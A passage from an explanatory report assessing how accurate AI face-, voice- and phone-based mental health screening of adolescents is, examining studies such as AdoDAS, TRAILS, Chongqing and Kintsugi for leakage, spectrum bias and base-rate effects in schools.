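All ten schools contributed children to the training, tuning and test groups, so a model could learn features of a particular school, such as its recording room or local accent, and do better on the test because of them. Luo and colleagues say that they tested unseen pupils under matched conditions, but not unseen schools, cultures, devices or clinical populations. Earlier studies they cite found that models performed worse on a different dataset or population, so the figures would probably be lower at a new school.

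### The words behind the best scores

The runner-up's system, *DASWeave*, from the University of Science and Technology of China, compares each child's behaviour across the four recordings. It subtracts measurements of the child reading the fable from measurements of the same child describing the previous day. A child who always speaks quietly will be quiet in both, so the subtraction removes much of that habit and leaves the change. The system similarly compares the child's happiest and saddest memories of the past week. This is a sensible way to handle pupils who habitually look blank or cheerful, but it uses a few minutes of one session and cannot correct for a bad day.

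Decision trees then search 47,150 measurements per child for useful patterns. In parallel, the language model Qwen3-8B, which the team trained further for this task, processes transcripts of the child's answers and written descriptions of how the child spoke. When the team removed components one at a time, removing the trees or the language model lowered F1 the most.

So part of the score comes from what the children said. A child who describes the saddest moment of the week may talk about crying at night or dreading school, and a counsellor who read the transcript would notice that too. The winning team also used transcripts. We can therefore learn little from these results about a camera in a corridor, which records no answers, or a test in which pupils only read aloud. The audio-visual baseline, with an AUROC of 0.72, is a better guide for those uses, although a more sophisticated model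 of face and voice might improve on it.

Another entry, described in *DynaBridge* (Teng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), finished fifth. The team, based at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, used a language model to summarise each child's answers and note any evidence for each of the 21 questionnaire items. The system had an F1 of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.76 on the 600 tuning children, but these fell to 0.47 and 0.73 on the hidden test. Such a drop is normal because teams choose their settings partly by how well they work on the tuning data, which is also a reason to discount studies that report only tuning or cross-validation results.

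The Ritsumeikan team also used each child's school and class when these were available. This can help a model because some classes report more distress than others, but it doesn't help at a school missing from the model's training data.

The researchers also tested a version that they did not enter in the competition. It used background facts that they had for the training and tuning children, such as family structure, whether the child was an only child, and whether school performance and emotional state had changed. F1 on the tuning children rose to 0.65 and AUROC to 0.84. No competition entry scored that high on the hidden test.

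Schools could get most of this information by asking. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a question about changes in emotional state is close to the questions in the DASS-21. Teng and colleagues give only a combined result for all the background facts, so the mood question may account for most of it. Even so, developers should show that a camera adds something to a few ordinary questions before they claim it is worth installing.

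### Predicting the answer to each question

The competition's second task was to predict each child's answer, from 0 to 3, to each of the 21 questions. Accurate predictions would give a counsellor something specific to ask a pupil about, such as panic.

The 64 eligible teams had little success. Luo and colleagues scored them by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The organisers' baseline scored 0.268, the median team 0.213 and the winner 0.278. The top five teams were within 0.012 of one another, so the improvements that raised the two leading entries' scores on the screening task did not produce a similar gain here.

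The leading systems' predictions of individual answers were, on average, further off than if they had predicted 0 every time. The children's mean scores for depression, anxiety and stress add up to 16.51. Halving this total, because the DASS-21 doubles its scores, and dividing by its 21 questions gives an average answer of 0.39. A program that always predicted 0 would therefore be wrong by 0.39 points on average, while the leading systems were wrong by 0.44 to 0.48.

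The all-zero program would be worthless because it would treat every child as free of symptoms, and its kappa would be 0. The teams were trying to maximise kappa, which requires a system to predict higher answers for some children and accept more small errors. The leading systems picked up some differences between children, but a counsellor should not rely on any of them to identify a particular pupil's symptoms.

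### Voices from the same cohort

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Speech Features and Machine Learning Models*, studied the voices of 8,215 adolescents aged 12 to 18. Like Xu and colleagues, they drew their sample from 11,427 Jiangsu pupils in a long-term study called SEARCH. The pupils read the same fable and answered four open questions. The face and voice results therefore come from largely the same young people.

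AdoDAS may also overlap with this cohort. Its children also read "The North Wind and the Sun" and filled in the DASS-21 at school, and Fei Wang of Nanjing Medical University is an author of all three papers. But AdoDAS covers ten schools, compared with eleven in SEARCH, and its children answered three open questions instead of four. Luo and colleagues anonymise the schools and do not name the cohort. Until they name it, it is safer not to assume that the three Chinese studies independently confirm one another.

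Li and colleagues used the pupils' own answers to the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire as the reference standard. They trained separate models for boys and girls on up to 378 acoustic measurements, covering pitch, loudness and how energy is spread across frequencies. For emotional symptoms, the best models had an AUROC of 0.74 in boys and 0.66 in girls. Sensitivity was 71 per cent in boys and 66 per cent in girls, and specificity was 64 per cent in boys and 57 per cent in girls.

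Some of the other categories are very broad. The study's cut-off for trouble with peers put 61 per cent of boys and 54 per cent of girls in the problem group, and it is not useful to screen for a condition that most pupils have.

The team's evaluation of its models has a more serious problem. A model trained on groups of very different sizes can neglect the smaller one. To prevent this, Li and colleagues used SMOTE, which creates artificial members of the smaller group by blending the measurements of real ones. Researchers should apply SMOTE only to the training data. If they apply it before setting the test data aside, the test data will include artificial pupils, some blended from real pupils in the training data, and the model can score well by recognising those blends.

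The published figures suggest that the study tested the system on equal numbers of adolescents with and without each problem. For emotional symptoms in boys, it reports an F1 score of 0.69. Given the stated sensitivity and specificity, that score is possible only if half the boys in the test had symptoms, but the real share was 23 per cent. The F1 scores for the other problems, in both sexes, also fit an even split. At the real base rates, F1 for emotional symptoms would be about 0.49 in boys, while flagging every boy would score 0.37. In girls it would be about 0.54, while flagging every girl would score 0.53.

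If artificial pupils inflated the results, AUROC should be highest where the smaller group was smallest, because those tests would contain the most artificial pupils. That is exactly the pattern in the results:

| Problem | Share of pupils above the cut-off | Share in the smaller group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperactivity, boys | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.783 |
| Hyperactivity, girls | 17.9% | 17.9% | 0.780 |
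| Emotional symptoms, boys | 23.0% | 23.0% | 0.738 |
| Emotional symptoms, girls | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0.658 |
| Peer problems, boys | 60.7% | 39.3% | 0.626 |
| Conduct problems, girls | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.622 |
| Conduct problems, boys | 42.3% | 42.3% | 0.597 |
| Peer problems, girls | 53.7% | 46.3% | 0.571 |

Part of this could have an innocent explanation, since a cut-off that few pupils reach picks out more extreme cases, which may be easier to hear. But that would not explain why peer problems in boys fit the order so closely, because the smaller group there is the boys without problems.

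The figures of 0.74 and 0.66 are therefore probably too high. Among the examples Li and colleagues list of acoustic differences between pupils with and without problems, the largest is a fifth of a standard deviation. A single measurement that differed by that much would have an AUROC of about 0.56. Combining many weak measurements can do better than using one, but the AdoDAS audio baseline, with an AUROC of 0.65 on a hidden test, is a more trustworthy estimate of what the voice contributes.

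### A stressful speech and social anxiety

In *Cross-sectional and longitudinal associations between anxiety and acoustic-prosodic markers in adolescents* (2025), Ciampelli, de Boer and colleagues used a more demanding speaking task and a stronger reference standard. They analysed recordings of 581 adolescents from TRAILS, a Dutch study that has followed 2,230 young people from the age of 11. At about 16, each spoke for six minutes about themselves and their lives in front of a camera and a research assistant who acted critically. The researchers had told them that a panel of peers would rank the performance. About three years later, a structured diagnostic interview established whether they had ever had an anxiety disorder.

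The team first compared 83 features of the voice with how anxious the participants said they were at 16. Four features had a statistically significant correlation with anxiety in boys, and one did in girls. The strongest, −0.19, was in boys, whose pitch range tended to be narrower the more anxious they were. About four in 83 tests should be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of the five correlations remained significant after the team corrected for this.

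The result that has attracted attention is for social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being judged by others. The researchers matched the 54 participants who had this diagnosis with 54 others by sex, age and education. Models based on the recordings at age 16 distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85 in boys and 0.74 in girls. For anxiety disorders of any kind, the figures were 0.73 and 0.67, although the paper's discussion gives 0.72 and 0.63.

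The data from Ciampelli and colleagues cannot establish their claim that the model recognised social anxiety disorder in boys three years in advance. The interview asked about disorders at any time in a person's life, so some participants may already have had the disorder when they gave the speech, in which case the model was detecting it rather than predicting it. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and explain that they had too few new cases to study separately.

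The groups were also small. The figure for boys comes from 44 people, half of whom had the disorder, and by a standard formula its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.73 to 0.97. The even split makes the task look easier than screening, since only 54 of the 581 adolescents had the diagnosis.

A separate analysis comes closer to real prediction because it accounts for how anxious the participants already were at 16. With voice features added, the model explained 5.4 percentage points more of the variation in later anxiety in boys and 10.9 more in girls. However, the team selected those features from 55 candidates using the same adolescents on whom it measured the fit. With fewer than 300 people of each sex, even random numbers selected this way could add several percentage points. Applying the same formula to a new group would show whether the voice features really improve prediction.

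It is also unclear what anxious speech sounds like. Girls in the TRAILS study who later had more anxiety had spoken faster, which fits some earlier research, but other studies have found that anxious people speak more slowly and pause more. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a scoping review whose nine studies on anxiety include TRAILS, found the direction of the changes less consistent for anxiety than for depression.

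The speaking task probably helped. Ciampelli and colleagues expected social anxiety to be the easiest disorder to detect because the task put people in the kind of situation that provokes it. A pupil who reads a fable in a quiet room is under much less pressure, so the result may not carry over to the Chinese schools' recordings. To reproduce it, a school would have to make every pupil give a deliberately stressful speech, including those who find this hardest.

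### Do the models work better for boys?

In both voice studies, the models appeared to do better for boys than for girls, at least for emotional symptoms and anxiety. One plausible reason, noted by Ciampelli and colleagues, is that boys' voices change much more at puberty, and a delay in this change may itself lead to stress with peers and social withdrawal. Another is that girls naturally use a wider range of pitch, which may hide the effects of anxiety. In Ciampelli and colleagues' social anxiety models, the most informative features for boys mainly concerned pitch and voice quality, while for girls pauses mattered too.

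However, the evidence for a real difference is weak. In the Jiangsu voice data, 23 per cent of boys and 36 per cent of girls had emotional symptoms, so the boys' test data probably contained more artificial pupils. Hyperactivity was about equally common in both sexes, and its AUROC was almost identical for boys and girls. In the TRAILS study, a gap of 0.11 between groups of 44 and 64 people could easily be due to chance.

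If the difference is real, voice screening would work less well for girls, who report more emotional symptoms than boys. Both teams trained and tested separate models for boys and girls, so a model could not improve its score by detecting a pupil's sex from the voice, as one trained on both sexes together could.

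## Why do some studies report accuracy above 90 per cent?

Studies that report accuracy above 90 per cent usually test their models on groups that are easier to tell apart than pupils in an ordinary school. Many compare hospital patients with healthy volunteers, and some let information about the test participants reach the model during training. Few test the finished model on people from elsewhere, where these advantages would disappear.

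### The Chongqing study

Zeng and colleagues published one of the most impressive recent results in April 2026. They recruited 771 adolescents aged 12 to 18 from a hospital outpatient department and secondary schools in Chongqing. Each participant watched two short, humorous videos in front of a camera, read four passages aloud and filled in a 20-item depression questionnaire written for Chinese pupils. Two psychiatrists then jointly conducted a structured diagnostic interview, and a senior colleague settled any disagreement.

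The Chongqing study's main strength is the interview, because it meant the models learned to predict a psychiatric diagnosis. The Jiangsu and AdoDAS models were trained on pupils' answers on a form. The Chongqing team also standardised the lighting, background noise and camera settings, and its software paused recording whenever a hand or hair covered the face.

The researchers compared five types of model, and XGBoost performed best. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

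| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every participant | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Neural network, face and voice | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, face and voice | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| XGBoost, face, voice and questionnaire | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The neural network flagged practically everyone, yet its accuracy was 71 per cent because 543 of the 771 participants (70 per cent) had depression. XGBoost's 93 per cent should therefore be compared with the 70 per cent anyone could get without a model by labelling every participant as depressed.

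XGBoost did much better than that. Zeng and colleagues do not report its specificity, but the other figures imply about 85 per cent. A sensitivity of 96 per cent means the model found about 523 of the 543 participants with depression. For 94 per cent of its flags to be correct, it must also have flagged about 35 of the 228 participants without depression, or 15 per cent. The positive predictive value was high mainly because so many participants had depression, and it would be much lower in a school.

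### Clear cases and clearly healthy people

Spectrum bias arises when a study compares clear cases with clearly healthy people and leaves out most of those in between. An adolescent who reaches a hospital clinic usually has symptoms bad enough for a parent or teacher to notice. In a school, many of the difficult decisions concern pupils who may or may not meet the criteria for depression, such as a boy who has slept badly and lost interest in football for two weeks.

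Zeng and colleagues do not report how many of the participants, or how many of the depressed participants, came from the clinic. But 70 per cent of the sample was depressed, so the clinic probably supplied a large share of the cases, unless the schools put forward pupils they already knew to be unwell.

The high agreement with the psychiatrists also suggests that few participants were borderline cases. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (2025), a meta-analysis of 105 studies, cites field trials in which clinicians agreed poorly on who had major depression. A model would be unlikely to match the psychiatrists' diagnoses 93 per cent of the time if many of the participants were people about whom psychiatrists disagree.

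The contrast between groups is easier to see in two small voice studies from Beijing Anding Hospital. One of them, *Multidimensional voiceprint feature assessment system for identifying the depression* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023), compared 55 young inpatients with depression and 55 healthy children, all of whom read a story and lists of words aloud. The system correctly identified 51 of the patients and 50 of the healthy children, a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent.

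Luo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation between depression and bipolar disorder in child and adolescents*, recruited 50 inpatients with depression, 50 with bipolar disorder and 50 healthy children. Their model put 95.6 per cent of the test participants in the right group. The two patient groups averaged 23 and 21 points on the Hamilton scale, which clinicians use to rate the severity of depression, while the healthy children averaged 1.7. Hardly anyone in the study can have had the mild symptoms common in schools.

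A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a measurement of the voice rises steadily with the severity of depression, and that its random variation is the same at every level of severity. If the average measurements of two groups are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. An AUROC of 0.96 requires a d of about 2.5. If the patients and the healthy children differ by 21 points on the Hamilton scale, each point is worth about 0.12 standard deviations. Now suppose that a school uses the same measurement, and that its depressed pupils average 12 points and the others 5. With a gap of only 7 points, d is about 0.8 and the AUROC falls to 0.72.

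The school averages are invented, but the example shows that a measurement can go from excellent to mediocre without any fault in the equipment or the model. In the Jiangsu study, removing the pupils with mild scores modestly improved the facial models.

### Differences that have nothing to do with mood

A model can also separate two groups by something other than depression. In Chongqing, girls made up 77 per cent of the depressed group and 48 per cent of the others. Flagging every girl and no boy would have given a sensitivity of 77 per cent, a specificity of 52 per cent and an AUROC of about 0.64, the average of the two. The model could have gained some of its accuracy by inferring sex from the face or voice.

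Sex cannot explain most of an AUROC of 0.96. A student's sex is useful information because girls have higher rates of depression, but a school knows it without a camera. Separate results for boys and girls would show how well the model works when it cannot use sex to distinguish between students.

The place of recruitment could matter more. If most of the depressed participants came from the clinic and most of the others from schools, anything that differed between the two places would help the model. For example, the rooms might echo differently, or patients might be more tense because they were about to see a psychiatrist. The standardised recording conditions reduce this risk but do not remove it. Researchers could check for it by training a model to tell clinic participants from school participants, using only people without depression. If it succeeded, the recordings would contain information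 about where participants were recruited, which a depression model could also use.

Medication is a particular problem in the Beijing studies because the models may have partly detected its effects on speech. All 55 patients in the 2023 study were taking antidepressants, and 32 were also taking antipsychotics. In the 2024 study, every patient with depression took an antidepressant and every patient with bipolar disorder took a mood stabiliser. Some of these drugs can cause a dry mouth, drowsiness or slower movement, all of which can alter speech. Detecting treatment would be little help to a school, which mainly wants to find pupils who have not yet received any.

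### Information that leaks into the test

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model before the test. In voice research, it often happens because researchers split the data by recording instead of by person, so the same person's recordings can end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then recognise that person's voice and repeat the label it learned for them, which does not help it with new voices.

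Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of speaker overlap on DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of 189 interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer. They varied how many speakers appeared in both the training and the test data, but kept the amount of training data constant so that it could not account for any improvement. All three types of model they evaluated performed better with overlap, and accuracy dropped sharply on new speakers. The team also tried a training method that discourages a model from using a speaker's identity, but a substantial gap between familiar and new speakers remained.

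Other work suggests that the effect can be large. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) reports that leakage raised F1 by 0.23 on recordings from 52 Mandarin speakers. The review *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) excluded 32 evaluations because the same speaker's recordings appeared in both the training and test data.

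This kind of leakage probably does not explain the Chongqing result. The largest training set in that study had 539 entries, which is 70 per cent of the 771 adolescents, so each adolescent seems to have been counted only once. Luo, Liu and colleagues also described the problem and kept all of a child's recordings on the same side of the split between training and test data.

Choosing which features to use can cause a less obvious leak. Luo, Wu and colleagues started with 6,373 features and kept the 120 that best separated their three groups. Their description suggests that they did this before setting aside the 45 test participants. If so, the test participants' data influenced the choice of features. With so many features, some would separate the groups by chance, and those would also look useful in the test because it included some of the same people.

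The 2024 result is also imprecise, since 95.6 per cent means that 43 of 45 people were classified correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 85 to 99 per cent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-based machine learning for rapid screening of bipolar disorder*, report the same accuracy for three groups of the same sizes. The two papers share several authors, so they may be based on the same children, and the later paper does not clearly add independent support.

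Resampling can also leak information, as it may have in the Jiangsu voice study. Suppose researchers enlarge the smaller group by including four copies of one participant's data, then randomly split all the data into 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. The chance that this participant's data ends up in both sets is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴, or about 75 per cent. Zeng and colleagues describe a safer approach, which gives the smaller group more weight during training and leaves the test data unchanged.

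Finally, researchers can try many thresholds on the test participants and report the one that works best, which partly fits the threshold to chance features of that sample. Reporting the best of several models has the same effect. Suppose six models each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and a team tests them all on the same 45 people. Chance alone typically moves each result by about 6 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the six would score about 88 per cent on average.

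The choice of model made little difference in Chongqing, where four of the five types had an AUROC of 0.95 or 0.96. The team does not report how it set its threshold.

Nested cross-validation guards against this problem. Researchers select the settings in an inner round of testing, then test them in an outer round on people not used in the selection. *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*, a Japanese voice study of 61 patients and 99 healthy controls, used this method and also matched the groups by age and sex. Researchers can therefore avoid several of these problems even with a small sample.

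### How common are these problems?

The speech meta-analysis covers 105 studies published between 2013 and April 2025. Many of them tested several models, so the reviewers pooled each study's highest and lowest results separately. Accuracy averaged 81 per cent for the highest results and 66 per cent for the lowest. Sensitivity was 84 per cent for the highest and 63 per cent for the lowest, and specificity was 83 and 60 per cent. Accuracy above 90 per cent is therefore well above average, even among the studies' highest results.

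The reviewers judged 50 of the studies, or 48 per cent, to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. Only 23 studies clearly included everyone they had enrolled in the analysis. A study can raise its accuracy by dropping people with poor recordings or unclear symptoms, whom a school would still have to screen. On average, 46 per cent of participants had depression, and the highest share in any study was 69 per cent, slightly below the share in Chongqing. Participants' reported ages ranged from 19 upwards, so the pooled figures are weak evidence of how well the models work on adolescents.

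The meta-analysis found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between validation methods, but it compared only ways of dividing a dataset, such as setting aside one part for testing or testing on each part in turn. It did not compare tests on speakers in the training data with tests on new speakers, or tests at the original site with tests elsewhere, so the result does not show that the way researchers test a model matters little.

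Muntean-Codrea and colleagues applied stricter entry rules, accepting only studies in which clinicians had assessed the participants and no speaker appeared in both training and test data. Among the 37 remaining evaluations, those that reported an AUROC still had a median of 0.86. This is good evidence that depressed patients often sound different from healthy people. But the median sample was 118 people, and only 12 evaluations tested a model on an independent dataset. Three took place in an active clinical or community setting. None used a finished model on new patients whose diagnoses had yet to be established.

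### Can a model beat the questionnaire it learned from?

About half the studies in the meta-analysis used the PHQ-9, or a version without its question on suicidal thoughts, to decide who was depressed. These studies cannot show that a model is better than the questionnaire, because they count every disagreement between the two as the model's mistake.

Suppose careful interviews would find depression in 100 of 1,000 pupils. A questionnaire flags 200 pupils, of whom 80 have depression and 120 do not. A camera system flags exactly the 100 pupils with depression. If researchers used the questionnaire as the reference standard, the camera system would appear to find only 80 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 40 per cent, and the 20 depressed pupils whom the questionnaire missed would count as false positives. A system that gave the same results as the questionnaire, including all its mistakes, would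 appear 100 per cent accurate.

To show that a camera adds something to a questionnaire, researchers could interview pupils on whom the two disagree, along with a random sample of those on whom they agree. They could also follow pupils for a year or two to see whether the camera's flags predict later diagnoses, self-harm or absence from school better than questionnaire scores do. The most persuasive result would be that the camera found many pupils with depression whom the questionnaire had missed.

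Zeng and colleagues already have much of the necessary data, since every participant completed both the questionnaire and the interview. Adding the questionnaire to the face and voice model raised its AUROC from 0.96 to 0.99, but they did not report the questionnaire's AUROC alone. If that was 0.98, the recordings added almost nothing. They could also count the depressed adolescents who scored below the questionnaire's cut-off and report how many of them the face and voice model identified. This would directly test their argument that recordings can make up for under-reporting.

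An emotion-recognition system may also have to outperform a very short questionnaire. *Calibration, Validation and Utility of ARTEMIS‐A* (Burn, Stochl and colleagues, 2026) tested a web application for secondary schools that selects each question according to the pupil's previous answers. Pupils needed a median of four questions and 67 seconds. The researchers compared the results with a standard diagnostic assessment in 103 young people. A system that needs five minutes of video would have to identify more of the pupils with mental health problems, or raise fewer false alarms, to justify taking longer and recording pupils' faces and voices.

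### A test at new schools

External validation means testing a finished model on people from a site or population it was not built on. Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, came close to this with pupils who had not sought help. Their system used a phone app that asked pupils to rate their mood, sleep, loneliness and negative thoughts each day. The app also collected sensor data such as location, step count and background noise, but the system did not analyse faces or voices.

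The first group was 103 pupils from three London schools, who used the app for two weeks. The main analysis covered the 67 who provided both ratings and sensor data. The team predicted whether pupils scored above the cut-offs on questionnaires about general difficulties, insomnia, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. It then recruited 90 more pupils from five other schools and tested the system on 45 of them.

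The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 0.5, however many pupils have the problem.

| Outcome | First group | 45 pupils from other schools |
|---|---|---|
| General difficulties | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Insomnia | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Eating disorder risk | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Performance held up for general difficulties but fell for the other three outcomes, most of all for suicidal thoughts. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 45 pupils. If about a third of them had suicidal thoughts, as in the first group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.63 would run from about 0.48 to 0.78, so the real performance could be close to guessing or nearly as good as before.

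The test was also easier than a fully external one because the training data included the other 45 new pupils, who were recruited at the same time and from the same set of schools as those tested. A school that buys a finished product would not normally provide data from half its pupils to train it first.

Most of the useful information seems to have come from the pupils' own ratings. In the first group, sensor data alone scored 0.63 for general difficulties and a worse-than-guessing 0.44 for insomnia. Adding sensor data to the ratings improved predictions for three of the outcomes, including suicidal thoughts, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77. But the pupils soon tired of answering, and only 14 of the 103 were still giving ratings on the last day.

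The study also provides direct evidence of spectrum bias. The model was almost always right about pupils with very high or very low scores, but was much less accurate for those near the cut-offs. The same model would have had far better results in a study that included only pupils with extreme scores.

### What evidence would justify use in schools?

Oddleifson, Vengurlekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Validity Evidence for Technology-Mediated Assessments*, looked for research on using phone surveys, phone sensors, wearables, motion tracking and virtual reality to assess young people's mental health. The review did not cover face or voice analysis as a separate method. It found ten studies with evidence on validity. None had systematically tested whether the methods were valid for screening in schools, and none had examined their social consequences, such as what happens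 to pupils after a result. The Chongqing study and the smartphone study, both published since, do not fill either gap, because they measured accuracy and did not follow what schools did with the results.

To fill these gaps, a developer could start with all the pupils in several ordinary schools, including those with mild or uncertain symptoms. Psychiatrists or trained interviewers would assess the pupils without seeing the model's scores. The developer would put each pupil's data in either the training set or the test set, but not both, choose the features and threshold without using the test data, and publish results separately for boys and girls.

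The team would then stop adjusting the model and its threshold and test both at new schools, with different staff, rooms and equipment. The pupils there would also complete a short questionnaire, and interviews would show which method found more of those who needed help. If the questionnaire did as well as the model, there would be little reason to continue with the model.

A system that passed would next need a small trial in daily use. Mlakar, Šafran and colleagues (2026) offer a partial model in *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health*. Experts first checked the questions in the screening interview, a randomised trial then examined whether young people found the format workable and acceptable, and experts finally assessed its clinical usefulness. These steps are sensible but do not establish whether screening improves health.

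That requires a randomised trial of outcomes. Some schools would use the new system, others a short questionnaire, and others their usual arrangements. Researchers should randomise whole schools, because pupils in the same school share counsellors, and too many flags could delay help for everyone. The trial then needs more pupils, because outcomes within a school tend to be similar. With m pupils per school and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of pupils grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02, that is about three times as many as if individuals were randomised.

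The trial would mainly measure the pupils' symptoms and daily functioning a year or more later. The researchers would also record how many pupils received treatment, how many had unnecessary assessments, and whether being flagged caused distress. An accurate system could still fail the trial if the schools had no one to see the pupils it flagged.

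## How many young people would be wrongly flagged or missed?

In a published test involving only adults, a commercial voice-analysis tool flagged 71 per cent of those with depression and 26 per cent of those without it. If the rates were the same among pupils and one in ten had depression, the tool would wrongly flag more than three pupils for every one it flagged correctly. It would also miss 29 of every 100 pupils with depression.

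### The Kintsugi voice study

Kintsugi Mindful Wellness developed software to detect signs of depression in a short recording of speech. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested it on people in the United States and Canada recruited through social media. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and spoke for at least 25 seconds in answer to the question "How was your day?" A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more counted as depression. The researchers trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on another 4,456. Its sensitivity was 71.3 per cent and its specificity 73.5 per cent.

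All the participants were at least 18, and their average age was 37. Decentrialz's trial listing, *Study Evaluating the Kintsugi Voice Device for Detecting Moderate to Severe Depression*, describes the plan for the company's next study, which was to test the tool against clinical interviews in 1,000 adults aged 22 and over. The calculations below therefore show what a tool with this accuracy would do in a school, but the Kintsugi software might be more or less accurate with teenagers.

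The published figures may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. The team set the model's thresholds to keep errors low but does not describe then checking them on a new group of people. It also excluded 6,574 people, 31 per cent of those otherwise eligible, because their audio files were unusable. A school would have to record such pupils again or screen them some other way.

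### What happens with 1,000 pupils

Suppose a school screens 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 have depression. The tool flags 71 of the 100 and misses 29. It also flags 26.5 per cent of the 900 pupils without depression, or about 239. The positive predictive value is

PPV = (0.713 × 0.10) ÷ (0.713 × 0.10 + 0.265 × 0.90) = 0.23

so 23 per cent of the flags are right. The result changes a great deal with the base rate:

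| Base rate | Affected pupils found | Affected pupils missed | Pupils wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 262 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 36 | 14 | 252 | 12% |
| 10% | 71 | 29 | 239 | 23% |
| 20% | 143 | 57 | 212 | 40% |

The total number of flags changes much less, from 269 at a base rate of 1 per cent to 355 at 20 per cent. A head teacher who sees about 300 flags therefore cannot conclude that depression is common in the school.

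A flag multiplies the odds that a pupil has depression by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is about 2.7. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 2.7 to 9. For half the flags to be right, a flag would have to multiply the odds by nine, which would require a specificity of 92 per cent at the same sensitivity.

A pupil who is not flagged may still have depression. About 4 per cent of unflagged pupils do, compared with 10 per cent of all pupils screened.

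A base rate of 10 per cent is slightly high if depression means a diagnosis. In *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*, Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening. In studies that recruited from schools or the community, diagnostic interviews found major depression in 3 to 9 per cent of young people. At 3 per cent, 8 per cent of the voice tool's flags would be right. But Zeng and colleagues cite a pooled figure of 24.6 per cent for depressive symptoms among Chinese adolescents, and at that rate 47 per cent of flags would be right. A vendor can make the same tool look much better by using a looser definition of depression, so a school needs to know which definition any quoted figure uses.

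Base rates also explain the finding by Mazur and colleagues that 69.3 per cent of their tool's flags were right. Just over 45 per cent of their participants had PHQ-9 scores above 10, perhaps because people with depression were more likely to volunteer.

The Chongqing face-and-voice model's flags were right 94 per cent of the time in a mostly depressed sample, but that share would fall even more in a school where 10 per cent of pupils have depression. If the model kept its sensitivity of about 96 per cent and specificity of about 85 per cent, among 1,000 pupils it would find 96 of the 100 with depression and wrongly flag about 136 others, so roughly 41 per cent of its flags would be right. That would still be a good screening test, but its sensitivity and specificity would probably both be lower among pupils with milder symptoms.

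### The recordings the tool did not classify

The Kintsugi tool has a third possible result, "Further Evaluation Recommended", for recordings that the model cannot classify with enough confidence. About a fifth of the people in the test (920 of 4,456) received this result, and Mazur and colleagues left them out when calculating sensitivity and specificity. Their recordings were the hardest to classify, so the tool's accuracy would probably have been lower if everyone had been included.

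The example of 1,000 pupils needs adjusting for those the tool would leave unclassified. In the study's supplement, Mazur and colleagues report that the unclassified group had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.7, the same as the average for everyone in the test. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the tool would leave a fifth of pupils with depression (20) and a fifth of those without it (180) unclassified. Among the remaining 800, the tool would find 57 pupils with depression, miss 23 and wrongly flag 191.

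If the school follows up all 200 unclassified pupils, it reaches 77 of the 100 pupils with depression, but it has to see 448 pupils in total, of whom only 17 per cent have depression. If it ignores the unclassified pupils, it misses 43 pupils with depression instead of 29. The other calculations in this section use the simpler version, in which every pupil gets a yes or a no.

### How questionnaires compare

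A school that wants to screen its pupils can already use a questionnaire, so an emotion-recognition system has to improve on that. Viswanathan and colleagues found seven studies that compared questionnaires for children or adolescents with diagnostic interviews. Sensitivity ranged from 59 to 94 per cent and specificity from 38 to 96 per cent. One study tested the PHQ-A, a version of the Patient Health Questionnaire for adolescents. The reviewers calculate that, at a base rate of 11 per cent, it would produce 53 false positives and miss 30 cases per 1,000 tests, which implies a sensitivity of about 73 per cent and a specificity of about 94 per cent.

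Other studies give less favourable results. The review *Comparison and application of depression screening tools for adolescents* cites a sensitivity of 89 per cent and a specificity of 73 per cent for the PHQ-9 among high school students in Pennsylvania. In *Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of Patient Health Questionnaire*, Luitel, Rimal and colleagues (2024) tested the PHQ-A on 413 adolescents in Kathmandu. Clinical psychologists interviewed the adolescents without knowing their scores. The best cut-off was 13 for those aged 12 to 14 and 11 for those aged 15 to 19.

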